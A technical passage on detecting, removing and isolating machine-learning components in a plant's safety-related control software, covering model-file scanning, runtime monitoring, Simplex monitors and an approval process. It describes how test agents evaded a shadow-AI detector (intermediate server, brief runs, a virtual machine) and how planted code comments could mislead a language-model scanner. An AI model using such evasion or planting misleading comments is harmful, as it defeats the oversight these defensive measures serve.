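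The entropy threshold can miss small encrypted models. Even in a random file, some byte values occur more often than others by chance, which lowers the entropy by about 184/n for a file of n bytes. An encrypted model of 10,000 bytes, about the size of the smallest on Farhoodi's list, would have an entropy of about 7.98 and be classified as unencrypted. Sun and colleagues also set the threshold at the average entropy of a sample of encrypted models, so some models in that sample were probably below it.

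Compressed files have high entropy, as encrypted files do. ModelXRay excluded compressed files by their signatures, which works for ordinary ZIP files and photographs but not for a compression method that the scanner doesn't recognize. The researchers later examined 23 apps that the tool had reported as having encrypted models and found that two did not use encryption and one had no machine learning.

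High entropy shows only that a file may be encrypted, not that it contains a model. The vibration monitor's file could equally contain a licence key or a list of passwords. High entropy would be a weak clue in a phone app with thousands of files, but the shutdown controller uses only a few packages, so the engineers could require the supplier to explain every encrypted file.

### Weights inside the compiled program

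Developers can also store the weights as a list of numbers in the source code. The compiler puts these numbers into the program next to its other constants, such as messages and lookup tables. Sun and colleagues note that some developers do this to protect their models, and that MACE, a framework from Xiaomi, can convert a model to C++ code automatically. ICU4X also stores weights in its source code, but not to hide them.

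Most of the methods above fail on such a model:

- There is no model file, so there is no signature to find.
- If the developers wrote the calculation themselves, there is no runtime and there are no framework names.
- If they *stripped* the program, which means removing the names of functions to save space, general terms such as "lstm" may be gone too.
- The weights have ordinary entropy, and they may be a small part of a large program.

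A scanner could look for long runs of 32-bit numbers in which nearly every fourth byte has one of the eight common values. This should find many lists of weights, but it would also find sound filters, calibration tables and the coordinates of 3D shapes. It would miss weights that developers had converted to 8-bit numbers to save space.

The search is easier with the source code. A reviewer can list every table of more than, say, 1,000 numbers and ask where it came from. ICU4X's dictionaries and its network would both be on this list. A reviewer can also look for code that performs the basic step of many neural networks, which is to multiply an input by a table, add the results and apply a function such as tanh.

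Without the source code, an analyst can *decompile* the program, translating its instructions back into a form people can read. Sun and colleagues think a determined attacker could recover a disguised model this way, but their own tools did not attempt it. The plant's engineers would have a harder task than an attacker, who usually knows that the app recognises faces and only has to find out how, because they would not know whether the program contains a model at all. For the shutdown controller, it is more practical to accept only suppliers who provide the source code.

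### SafetyCore

Searching the whole display can still miss a model that belongs to the operating system. In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service that apps can use to check images for nudity on the phone itself. Google Messages uses it to blur such images and show a warning.

Guyomard and colleagues found the model on a Pixel 6 phone with Android 15 by searching for `TFL3` at byte 4 of the files that the service had downloaded. Google had not encrypted the model, so they didn't need to run anything.

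The signature showed that the file was a model but not what it did. The model's input was a block of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, which suggested a colour photograph, and its output was four numbers. Some of the output numbers rose above 0.5 when the researchers gave the model explicit images, but none did for harmless images. An engineer who finds an unexplained model at the plant could investigate it in much the same way.

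The messaging app blurs pictures based on the output of a neural network that belongs to a different program. A scan of only the app's own files would not find the network, but by the test used here the network still counts as a learned component of the app. The plant's engineers therefore have to list the operating-system services that the display uses, especially those for text recognition, speech and images. They have to search the installed system as well as the installation files, because a service may download its model later.

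### Models that a program downloads or calls

The alarm sorter's weights are not on the computer until an operator opens the alarm list. Sun and colleagues found 109 similar apps that had a machine-learning library but no model, and concluded that these apps must download their models. They could not observe the downloads, because that would have meant installing tens of thousands of apps and triggering the right feature in each.

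The translator leaves even fewer traces, because it has no runtime on the computer either. Sun and colleagues searched for the client libraries of three services, from Google, Amazon and Baidu, and found them in 1,341 apps, nearly as many as had a model on the phone. Their search would have missed any app that contacted these services through ordinary web requests instead of a client library.

### Watching a program while it runs

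The engineers can install the display on a test computer and record which files it opens, which libraries it loads and which network connections it makes. The files would include `gauge.dat`, the libraries would include any inference runtime, and the network connections would reveal the alarm sorter and the translator.

This method can also reveal encrypted models, because a program has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Sun and colleagues built a second tool that searched an app's memory for the same kind of signatures as in files, and for words that describe a network's layers, such as "conv1" and "relu". They tried it on 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 and extracted models from 18 of those.

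The main weakness of watching a program is that it reveals only the components that run during the test. The feature never ran in 53 of the apps, in some cases because the app required a local phone number or bank account. At the plant, the display might run a model only when the pressure exceeds 2.4 bar, so the engineers could watch it for a month of normal operation without detecting the model. They should use the test computer to simulate alarms, sensor failures and high pressure, and open every screen.

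Recording the use of accelerators, such as graphics processors, is less helpful because small models don't need them. Of the apps in which ModelXRay found a model, 54% used a graphics processor, but only 24 of the 178 from Google Play did. Xu and colleagues estimated that 80% of the models they could measure would take less than 15 milliseconds on a phone's ordinary processor. The display would also cause false alarms, because it may use the graphics processor to draw pressure curves.

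The Thai line breaker would not appear in any of these records. It opens no file, loads no runtime and contacts no server, and its calculations look like any other arithmetic.

### A detector for unapproved AI agents

Companies have a similar problem with AI agents that employees install without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, a program that looks for such agents on Windows computers. It compares running programs and their network connections, installed software, and settings with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of model services and related sites.

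Agents are hard to detect because they can behave just like ordinary programs. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do many tools for installing software. To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents and, for three of them, a *behavioural twin*, which is the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. The three twins and six other harmless programs were the nine cases a detector should ignore. The test also included three AI components that were not agents: a program that loaded an inference runtime, a tool server for agents, and a program that only sent requests to a model. Canale and Soulis ran every case five times on one computer.

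| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 | Other AI components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scripts with a secure connection that run commands | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with a secure connection that runs commands | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The figures cover what each detector found in most of the five runs. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins. Agent Detector could distinguish the agents from the twins by checking which service each program communicated with.

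Canale and Soulis warn that their results overstate the detector's accuracy. They had corrected the detector after it made mistakes on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. With only 12 agents, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The detector missed all three other agents, which they designed to test its limits. One reached its model through an unknown intermediate server, one ran for only five seconds between scans, and one ran inside a virtual machine.

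Timing made a large difference. One agent connected to its model only part of the time, and 40 scans at random moments found it 15 times. If each scan has this chance independently, five scans would find the agent with probability

1 − (25/40)⁵ ≈ 90%

But when Canale and Soulis scanned for the same agent on a regular schedule from an administrator account, they missed it in all five runs because the connection was closed during each scan. For some large providers, the detector also depended on Windows' cache of recently used domain names, whose entries expired within five minutes even if the connection stayed open much longer.

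Most of the detector's signals don't apply to the operator display, because the gauge reader runs no commands and contacts no service. The test with the inference runtime is the closest to the plant's problem, and the detector passed it by recognising the name of a library. The detector would probably have failed if a developer had renamed the library or built it into the main program.

A neural network and a sound filter both multiply and add numbers, so an engineer can't tell from their behaviour alone which one has fitted weights. But a plant's control-room computer may need to connect to only two or three services, while office laptops need thousands. Engineers can therefore block every other connection, which stops tools that rely on outside services, such as a translator or an alarm sorter, without anyone having to recognise them as AI.

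### Scanners that use a language model

The searches above follow fixed rules, so they raise many false alarms and miss anything the rules don't describe. Some newer scanners pass the results to a language model. Cisco's AI BOM, for example, collects candidates with fixed rules, then uses a language model to confirm or remove each one and look for components the rules missed. Its main command, `analyze`, requires a language model, but `watch`, which rescans a folder whenever it changes, uses only the fixed rules.

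A language model could help with the code that loaded the gauge reader through a settings file. Given both files, it might identify `gauge.dat` as a model. It could also identify the matrix calculations in ICU4X as a neural network, which a search for framework names would miss.

Using a learned component to enforce a ban on learned components can be consistent, because the scanner is only a support tool and its language model is never deployed in the control room. A more serious problem is that the model can remove candidates. If it wrongly classifies `gauge.dat` as harmless, the engineers may never hear of the file, even though a simple rule had found it.

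Suppose the rules produce 40 candidates, five of them real, and the language model has a 2% chance of wrongly removing each real one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all five stay on the list is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each candidate could check all 40 in less than seven hours. For a display that changes a few times a year, saving those hours hardly justifies a roughly 10% chance of losing at least one real component, though a company with thousands of programs might decide differently.

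Two scans of the same code may also give different lists for no visible reason. Cisco says that with a slow model, wrong settings can lead to a "silent deterministic-only fallback", in which the scanner uses only its fixed rules and doesn't tell the user. The engineers also have to send code from the plant's software to an outside company unless they run the language model on their own computer, which the scanner allows.

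Comments in the scanned code can also influence a language model's result. A package's author could add a comment that falsely describes a table of weights as a list of calibration constants. Such a comment would not affect a rule that searches for `TFL3`.

If the scanner decides whether a new version of the display may be installed, it is also a release gate, and the case against learned components in governance software applies to it. The language model should then be able to add candidates but not remove them, and a person should dismiss false alarms. `analyze` doesn't work this way, so the plant would have to base the gate on fixed rules and treat the language model's report as advisory.

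Cisco describes the language model as "eliminating false positives", which is a vendor's claim about its own product. The scanner includes a command that compares its results with a list of correct answers and calculates precision and recall. The engineers could build a small test program containing the five components from the start of this section and some harmless lookalikes, such as sound filters and encrypted licence keys, and run each scanner on it several times. They should repeat the test whenever the scanner or its language model changes.

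## Removing learned components and showing that none remain

Suppose the engineers run a scanner on the operator display and it reports no learned components, a result they call a *clean scan*. This doesn't prove that the display has none, because the scanner may have missed one. How much a clean scan should reassure them depends on how common learned components are, what share of them the scanner finds, and how often it raises a false alarm.

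### What a clean scan proves

In this invented example, the display has 200 packages, each with a 1% chance of containing a learned component. The scanner flags 90% of the packages that contain one and 2% of those that don't. Before the scan, the chance that at least one package contains a learned component is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a package contains one even though it scanned clean:

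P(learned | clean) = P(clean | learned) × P(learned) / P(clean)

= 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00103

That is about 1 in 970 for a single package. If all 200 scan clean, the chance that at least one still hides a learned component is

1 − (1 − 0.00103)²⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

The scan has provided evidence, but a one-in-five chance of being wrong is too high to claim that the display is free of learned components. If the shutdown controller has five packages, the same calculation gives a 4.9% chance that it contains a learned component before the scan and 0.5% after it. Using fewer packages therefore greatly reduces the chance that a learned component remains.

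If a first scan of 200 packages flags nothing, the engineers should check that the scanner actually read the files before they trust the result. On average this scanner flags about six packages, of which two contain a learned component and four don't. Even if none of the 200 contained a learned component, the chance of no false alarms would be only about 2%. More often, the engineers will investigate about six flagged packages and remove the learned components they find. There will still be an 18% chance that at least one of the other 194 packages contains a learned component.

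The 1% is mostly a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Packages with a learned component | Chance of at least one before the scan | After 200 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 2% |
| 1% | 87% | 19% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 66% |

The calculation also assumes that packages are independent, so that a hidden model in one doesn't change the chance of a hidden model in another, but real packages often share authors and code. Suppose the 200 packages belong to 20 families of ten, and in each family either all ten contain the same model or none do. If the scanner also gives the same result for the whole family, the chance that a hidden model remains after a clean scan is only 2%, so assuming independence overstated the risk in this case.

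This calculation is too optimistic when the engineers combine scanners. A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the chance that a model remains from 19% to about 2% if the two scanners' mistakes were unrelated. If both look for the names of known frameworks, they will miss the same models and the chance will stay near 19%. The 90% detection rate may also be wrong for this program. If the only models in the display are compiled into the code and the scanner can't detect that kind, the chance that a model remains is still 87% after a clean scan.

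### Permitted lists and controlled builds

IEC 61508-3 has an informal scale for how rigorously a method shows that software has a required property. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023) reproduces it:

- **R1** has few or no objective criteria for success. Field trials are an example.
- **R2** has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with a coverage measure.
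- **R3** uses systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof or "architectural constraints that guarantee the property".

The standard suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4. This scale is useful here, although the committee didn't write it with learned components in mind. A scan with a measured detection rate is R2 at best. To get closer to R3, the team has to build the software in a way that keeps unreviewed components out.

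The first step is to replace the scanner's list of forbidden packages with a list of permitted ones, including the name, version and checksum of each. The build fails if it includes any other package. This keeps out ICU4X, which a scanner finds only by name, until somebody has reviewed it. The version and checksum are necessary because a new release can add a model without changing the package's name.

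A permitted list is only as reliable as the reviews used to compile it. If reviewers find 95% of the learned components that the scanner missed, and what they miss is unrelated to what the scanner misses, the 19% falls to about 1%. At four hours per package, though, the first review would take 800 hours for the display and 20 for the controller. Reviewers would then have to check the changes in every update.

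The team should also keep local copies of the reviewed packages and build from those, so that the build still uses the reviewed files if the author later changes or withdraws them. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has a command that copies the source code of all dependencies into a local folder. Python packages are often harder to review because many contain compiled libraries, so the team may have to get the source code and compile it. The main drawback of local copies is that somebody has to watch for security fixes and add them.

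The build computer should have no network connection. If a build step tries to download a model, the build fails and the engineers can see why. But a package such as mdkit can also fetch its inference runtime at first use, which an isolated build doesn't prevent, so the plant also has to restrict the control-room computer's connections.

A *reproducible build* produces the same bytes every time from the same source code, tools and instructions. Two engineers can build the display on separate computers and compare checksums. If the checksums match, the program very probably came from the reviewed source code, unless both computers had the same faulty or compromised tool. Developers first have to remove differences such as build dates and local folder names, which can take a lot of effort in a large program. Matching checksums don't show that the source code is free of models, because if ICU4X's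 network is in the source, both builds will include it.

Finally, the build needs a rule for files that nobody can classify. Most scanners say nothing about a file they don't recognise, so `gauge.dat`, the gauge reader's renamed model, gets through. A stricter check treats it as a failure:

```
for each package and file that goes into the program:
    if its checksum is on the permitted list:  continue
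    otherwise:                                 stop and print its name
```

This check would catch `gauge.dat` and the encrypted vibration model without relying on what a model looks like. It would also stop for every new icon. If developers respond by adding checksums automatically, the check becomes worthless, so a second person should approve each addition.

None of these measures covers a model on a remote server or in the operating system, so the engineers also need to control the program's connections and the services it may use.

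### Deleting, switching off or replacing a component

Once the engineers find a learned component, the simplest response is to delete the feature that needs it. For example, they could convert the manuals in advance and install the display without markitdown. They would then rebuild the lock file and check that no other dependency path to onnxruntime remains, such as the one through screen-check.

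If the package allows it, they can instead leave the component out at build time, as with ICU4X's neural network. This is better than a run-time setting, which leaves the weights in the program and lets somebody turn the feature on by mistake. But Cargo normally builds a single copy of a package with all the optional features that any part of the program enables, so the network is included if another dependency enables it, even if the display does not.

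It is much easier to show that a known model is gone than to show that no model exists. The engineers have the known model's weights, so they can search the finished program for a long run of the same bytes. They should first run the search on the old version to make sure it finds those bytes there.

A third choice is a rule-based replacement, such as ICU4X's dictionary. For the plant's manuals, a few rules may be enough to replace magika. PDF files normally begin with `%PDF`, and modern Word files are ZIP archives with a recognisable set of files inside. The rules would handle fewer file types than magika, and the plant would have to maintain its own version of markitdown or depend on somebody who does. Tuning can also turn a replacement into another learned component, for example if developers adjust 50 thresholds until the rules match the old model's output and can't explain any of the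 values.

The last choice is to keep the component but separate it from the safety function. This doesn't help if the plant's rule bans learned components from the whole program. If the rule protects only the safety function, separation can be enough, but the engineers need to show that it works.

### Non-interference in memory and in time

If the supplier's network and the 2.6 bar rule run on the same computer, a bug in the network's inference runtime could overwrite the number 2.6 in memory with 26. The runtime could also occupy the processor for three seconds, so that the rule runs too late to close the valve within two seconds. Either failure could happen however accurate the network's predictions are.

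*Non-interference* means that one piece of software can't corrupt, delay or block another on the same computer. IEC (2010) lists Annex F of Part 3 as describing techniques for achieving it. The annex is guidance and remains so in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, which has headings for the causes of interference, independence in space and time, the supporting software and the programming language.

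Independence in space means that the network's software can't reach the memory or devices that the rule needs. Many processors have a memory protection unit, which checks each access against a table of permitted addresses and blocks any that isn't allowed. If only the rule may write to the address that holds the limit of 2.6, the bug in the runtime causes an error in the network but doesn't change the limit.

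Independence in time means the rule always gets enough processor time before its deadline. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Checkpoints and Temporal Separation* (2017) describes separate processors as ideal for this, though they cost more. On a single processor core, an operating system can reserve fixed periods for each program. Software timers are cheaper but weaker. In one example from the paper, a timer reports an error if a task runs less than 45 or more than 55 time units after its last run. The timer detects the delay but doesn't prevent it, so the system also needs a safe response. WITTENSTEIN sells a product of this kind.

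The paper also treats two cores of one processor as equivalent to two processors. This seems too generous, because cores usually share memory and often a cache, so a busy program on one can slow down the other. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran neural networks next to safety software on a single chip. They divided the cache between the two and reserved memory bandwidth for each, which would have been unnecessary if the cores were independent.

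The researchers separated the neural network from the safety software with a *hypervisor*, a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. In their first test system, the neural network ran under Linux in one virtual machine and the safety software ran under a small real-time operating system in the other. In their second, a wheeled rover, both virtual machines ran Ubuntu Linux. The safety side also used ROS2, a large collection of robotics software, and ready-made drivers from the suppliers. The researchers removed unnecessary services and internet access from that side, but they reported that ROS2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Isolating a safety function from a neural network is of limited value if the function depends on a large amount of other unverified software.

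Assessors can find it hard to judge such arguments. Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, notes that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of non-interference for existing software in the same system, and asks how anyone can establish that the analysis was done well. The easiest solution for the plant is to use separate computers.

### One-way data flow

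Separate computers usually still exchange data. In guidance on plant control, The 61508 Association (2023) distinguishes air-gapped systems from interfaced ones. Air-gapped systems have separate networks, controllers and engineering workstations. Interfaced systems add a data link, typically a simple serial cable. The guidance also names two more closely combined arrangements, integrated and common. The plant's display needs pressure readings from the controller, so an interfaced arrangement is the natural choice.

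If data can flow only from the controller to the display, nothing in the display can affect the controller through the link. A *data diode* can enforce this in hardware, for example with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. But the controller then gets no confirmation that the display received its readings, so the display should show the time of the last reading to let an operator notice when the data is old. People also need another way to change the pressure limit, such as a workstation connected directly to the controller.

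This simple argument no longer holds if the plant's operators want the supplier's network to close the valve early, because the network then has to send a signal back. The link could carry only a "close" signal, with no way to open the valve or keep it open, so that a faulty network couldn't stop the 2.6 bar rule from working.

In Nesti and colleagues' test systems, the networks steered the machines, so their commands had to reach the safety side. The systems used two one-way buffers, one in each direction. LDRA's *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software* recommends treating all such data as potentially corrupt and checking it on arrival. A range check is easy to write and catches a motor command of 900 volts, but not one of 5 volts in the wrong direction. To catch that error, the receiving side needs information about the machine.

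### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* lets a complex controller run a machine while a simple, verified one is ready to take over. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, according to his student Crenshaw's dissertation (2008). The complex controller can be a neural network, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) mentions that it could even be a human pilot.

Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or remove any. A verified check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct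 no matter how bad the fast program is.

A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no quick way to tell whether the command is the best one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets all the safety limits, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car travelling at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, but the state is not recoverable because the controller can't stop the car in time.

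The plant would have a similar arrangement if a learned process controller regulated the feed and the 2.6 bar rule could shut it off. Suppose the vessel has to stay below 3 bar, and the pressure can rise by at most 0.15 bar per second, whatever the process controller does. (These figures are invented.) Closing the valve takes up to two seconds, during which the pressure can rise by 0.3 bar, so the plant can recover only from pressures below 2.7 bar. The rule runs every 0.1 seconds, which adds 0.015 bar, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.02 bar. The latest safe point to act is therefore

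3 − 0.3 − 0.015 − 0.02 = 2.665 bar

and the limit of 2.6 bar leaves a small margin. The process controller's weights appear nowhere in this calculation. That is the main attraction of Simplex, since the engineers don't have to understand the network to show that the vessel is safe.

The calculation also shows whether the valve has enough time to act. The 61508 Association's software guide defines the *process safety time* as the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. If the pressure is normally 2 bar, the process safety time is about 6.7 seconds at the fastest rise. The pressure takes four seconds to reach 2.6 bar, which leaves 2.7 seconds for the valve, and it needs two seconds.

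According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the assumed faults. The first two conditions are again non-interference, so Simplex depends on it.

Several complex controllers that check each other are a poor substitute for the simple one. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that running copies doesn't protect against an error they all share. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of Sha's 2001 paper, reports that reliability depends more on a simple and reliable core than on how different the versions are.

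The Boeing 777 uses this principle without machine learning. Its normal flight-control software is complex and works well in a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in states that the backup can handle. Because an aircraft can't just stop, the backup has to be able to fly it, and verifying that takes much more work than verifying a rule that closes a valve.

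### One takeover on a pendulum

Nesti and colleagues' first test system was a pendulum that must balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. A neural network with 769 parameters normally controls the arm's motor. The simple controller multiplies the pendulum's angles and speeds by fixed numbers calculated using standard control theory.

The monitor decides between the two with a single number, which the researchers call an instability index:

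I = xᵀ P x

Here x contains the two angles and the two speeds, and P is a fixed 4 × 4 table. The index I is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. An optimisation set P so that, according to the pendulum's equations, the simple controller can recover from any state in which I is below 1. P comes from those equations rather than from examples, so it isn't a learned component.

A takeover goes as follows:

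1. The safety side measures the angles, works out the speeds and sends all four values to the network.
2. The network computes a motor command and sends it back. In the researchers' measurements, the whole exchange took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4 milliseconds available.
3. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates I and checks that the network has sent a fresh command.
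4. As long as I stays below 1 and the commands arrive on time, the motor follows the network.
5. Somebody pushes the pendulum and the network handles it badly. When I reaches 1, the monitor disconnects the network and the motor follows the simple controller.
6. The simple controller brings the pendulum back towards balance. The network takes over again once I falls below 0.1.

The table shows how this might look, with invented times and values:

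| Time after the push | I | In control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.04 | Network |
| 40 ms | 0.55 | Network |
| 80 ms | 1.02 | Simple controller |
| 300 ms | 0.42 | Simple controller |
| 520 ms | 0.09 | Network |

The simple controller is in control at 300 milliseconds even though the index is lower than at 40 milliseconds, when the network is in control with an index of 0.55. The two thresholds differ on purpose, because if the network could return as soon as the index fell below 1, control might switch back and forth rapidly, and frequent switching can itself make a machine unstable.

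Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in traditional Simplex designs, the simple controller stays in control after a takeover. That would suit the plant, because after a shutdown somebody should find out why the pressure rose before restarting the process controller.

### When the switching condition is wrong

Simplex requires proof that the switching condition is safe, instead of proof that the network is. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching condition the key challenge in designing such a system. For example, if I is 0.98 for the pendulum, the monitor lets the network's next command through. A bad enough command could then move the pendulum beyond the point where the simple controller can recover it, before the monitor checks again.

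To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the state after each command and check the prediction. Nesti and colleagues say so, but they left the prediction out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. They also varied the numbers in the pendulum's equations by 5% and found no unrecoverable state at the edge of the estimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. This is good enough for a pendulum in a laboratory, but they acknowledge that it isn't a proof. The plant's calculation avoids the problem by allowing for the largest possible rise between two checks.

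The researchers couldn't calculate the rover's recoverable states, so they set the limits by experiment. The monitor slowed the rover as it approached an obstacle and finally stopped it. They tested the front limits by driving the rover at a wall at close to full speed, about 3 metres per second. They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered this safe because the network's output could never exceed 1 metre per second.

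That last step is a mistake in principle, because it relies on the component the monitor is supposed to guard against. In another experiment, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's output to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, the monitor slowed it several times, and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. The result is encouraging, but the reason given for the smaller zones no longer applied in that test.

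Limits often come from testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts such limits as useful evidence but not as formal guarantees. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists incomplete coverage, old data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts as other ways the monitor can fail, and recommends setting a deadline for the response to each condition. The deadline matters because even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the machine to stop.

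An engineer can make almost any monitor safe by having it take over constantly, but then the complex controller serves no purpose. Weekly shutdowns also give a plant's staff a reason to raise the limit. The margin therefore has to be large enough for safety but small enough that staff leave the limit alone.

A variant covers cases where nobody can verify a backup controller in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevent collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes give unsafe commands. This could help where no simple controller exists, but the plant has one and would gain nothing from replacing a short rule with a more complicated check.

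### Monitors that rely on the same learned perception

Suppose the plant replaces its pressure sensor with a camera pointed at a dial, and the gauge reader supplies the number that the rule compares with the 2.6 bar limit. The rule is still correct and anyone can read it, but if the gauge reader outputs 2.4 when the dial shows 2.9, the valve stays open.

The safety of a simple controller therefore depends on the accuracy of the information it gets. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) makes the same point about lane detection in fog: a controller that is safe with perfect perception is not guaranteed to be safe when a neural network does the perceiving. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that watches for collisions between a landing aircraft and vehicles on the ground. The monitor has only sensor estimates of the vehicles'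 positions, which may differ from their true positions.

This problem has been serious in practice. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated vehicles with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, apparently the Uber crash in Tempe, the system ignored a pedestrian after changing her classification. A monitor that received the same list of obstacles would not have detected a need to brake.

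Their solution is a second obstacle detector without machine learning. It uses a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and groups the measured points into obstacles by geometry. To avoid a collision, a vehicle only has to know that something is there, how far away it is and whether it is low enough to hit. They therefore left out classification, such as telling a person from a truck, which made the task small enough to analyse.

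The analysis shows which obstacles the detector can be relied on to find. In a simplified example, it always finds an obstacle whose height y satisfies

y ≥ a x + b

where x is the distance and a and b depend on the LiDAR. With invented values of a = 0.002 and b = 0.02 metres, it finds everything at least 10 centimetres high within 40 metres. The vehicle must then drive slowly enough to stop within 40 metres. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions and covers only missed obstacles, but nobody has a comparable result for the neural detector.

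*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that engineers can lose the guarantee if they try to improve the safety detector by feeding it information from the learned part through certain connections. The paper's own design uses learned lane detection, but only to judge how critical an obstacle is, and the paper claims that this design keeps the guarantee. However, it reduces the risk less than the original design does when several learned functions fail at once.

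Nesti and colleagues also kept learned perception out of the rover's monitor, which used only the LiDAR, not the camera. The equivalent for the plant is to keep the pressure sensor wired to the controller and use the gauge reader only for information.

### When people rely on the advice

The remaining difficulty concerns people rather than software. Suppose the supplier's network runs on a separate computer, receives data through a one-way link and only displays a warning when it expects the pressure to rise. On paper it is outside the safety function. Before it arrived, operators watched the pressure curve and corrected nine out of ten slow rises before the 2.6 bar rule had to act. After a year of accurate warnings they watch the curve less closely, and when the network misses an unusual cause, so do they. If they now correct only half of the slow rises, the vessel reaches its limit five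 times as often. (These figures are invented.)

The network can still influence the controller through the operator, who has started to rely on the warning instead of looking. Every test of non-interference would still pass, because no data flows from the network to the controller. The drivers who didn't react when Autopilot missed an obstacle seem to have relied on it in a similar way.

The engineers can check whether operators depend on the network's warnings by turning them off for a few shifts, with extra staff present, and timing how quickly operators notice a pressure rise. They can also keep counting how often the 2.6 bar rule is triggered. If operators do worse without the warnings than they did before the network was installed, or say they can't run the plant safely without it, the network has become part of the safety function in practice. The plant then has to either assess it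 as part of that function or retrain the operators and then remove it.

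## How approval of a future AI dependency is designed

The maintainers of markitdown put a neural network into the plant's display by adding one line to a manifest. With a permitted list and a controlled build, the engineers would notice the next such component before it reached the control room, but they would still have to decide whether to allow it. Suppliers will also offer them products that openly use AI. Some of these may be worth having, so the plant needs a procedure for approving a few machine-learning components and rejecting the rest.

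| Step | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal by default | The build rejects a learned component that has no written approval | Nobody can add one by accident |
| 2. Written request | The requester states the need and the alternatives without machine learning | A simpler solution may turn up |
| 3. Classification | The engineers record the technology class, usage level and SIL | The same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another |
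| 4. Evidence | The requester supplies tests that match the classification | Weak evidence is unsafe, and excessive demands make people avoid the process |
| 5. Independent review | Somebody with no stake in the request checks it, and a manager accepts the risk | People judge their own proposals too kindly |
| 6. Conditions | The approval names a version, a place and a use | The evidence covers nothing else |
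| 7. Expiry date | The approval ends unless somebody renews it | Temporary exceptions tend to stay |
| 8. Reopening | Certain events suspend the approval | A changed model is no longer the one that the reviewer checked |

Most of these steps have precedents in rules for medical devices, industrial plants and US federal agencies.

### Refusal by default

The build check already rejects any dependency that isn't on the permitted list, so a developer who wants to add a machine-learning component has to request approval. If components were allowed unless someone objected, a model could be included because nobody knew about it.

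US federal agencies have a narrower version of this default. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, aims mainly to speed up the use of AI and directs agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks. But it also sets seven minimum practices for *high-impact AI*, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document them, and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

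### The written request

A request should describe the problem before it proposes a product. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that owners of systems that control physical equipment consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they turn to AI. The guidance is voluntary, and eight other agencies in seven countries co-signed it that December.

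CISA's guidance includes a fictional request for a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The request sets targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so the owner can later judge whether the system was worth having. But it doesn't compare the system with a simpler method, even though the guidance recommends doing so. The plant's form should include the best rule the requester could think of and how it performed on the same data.

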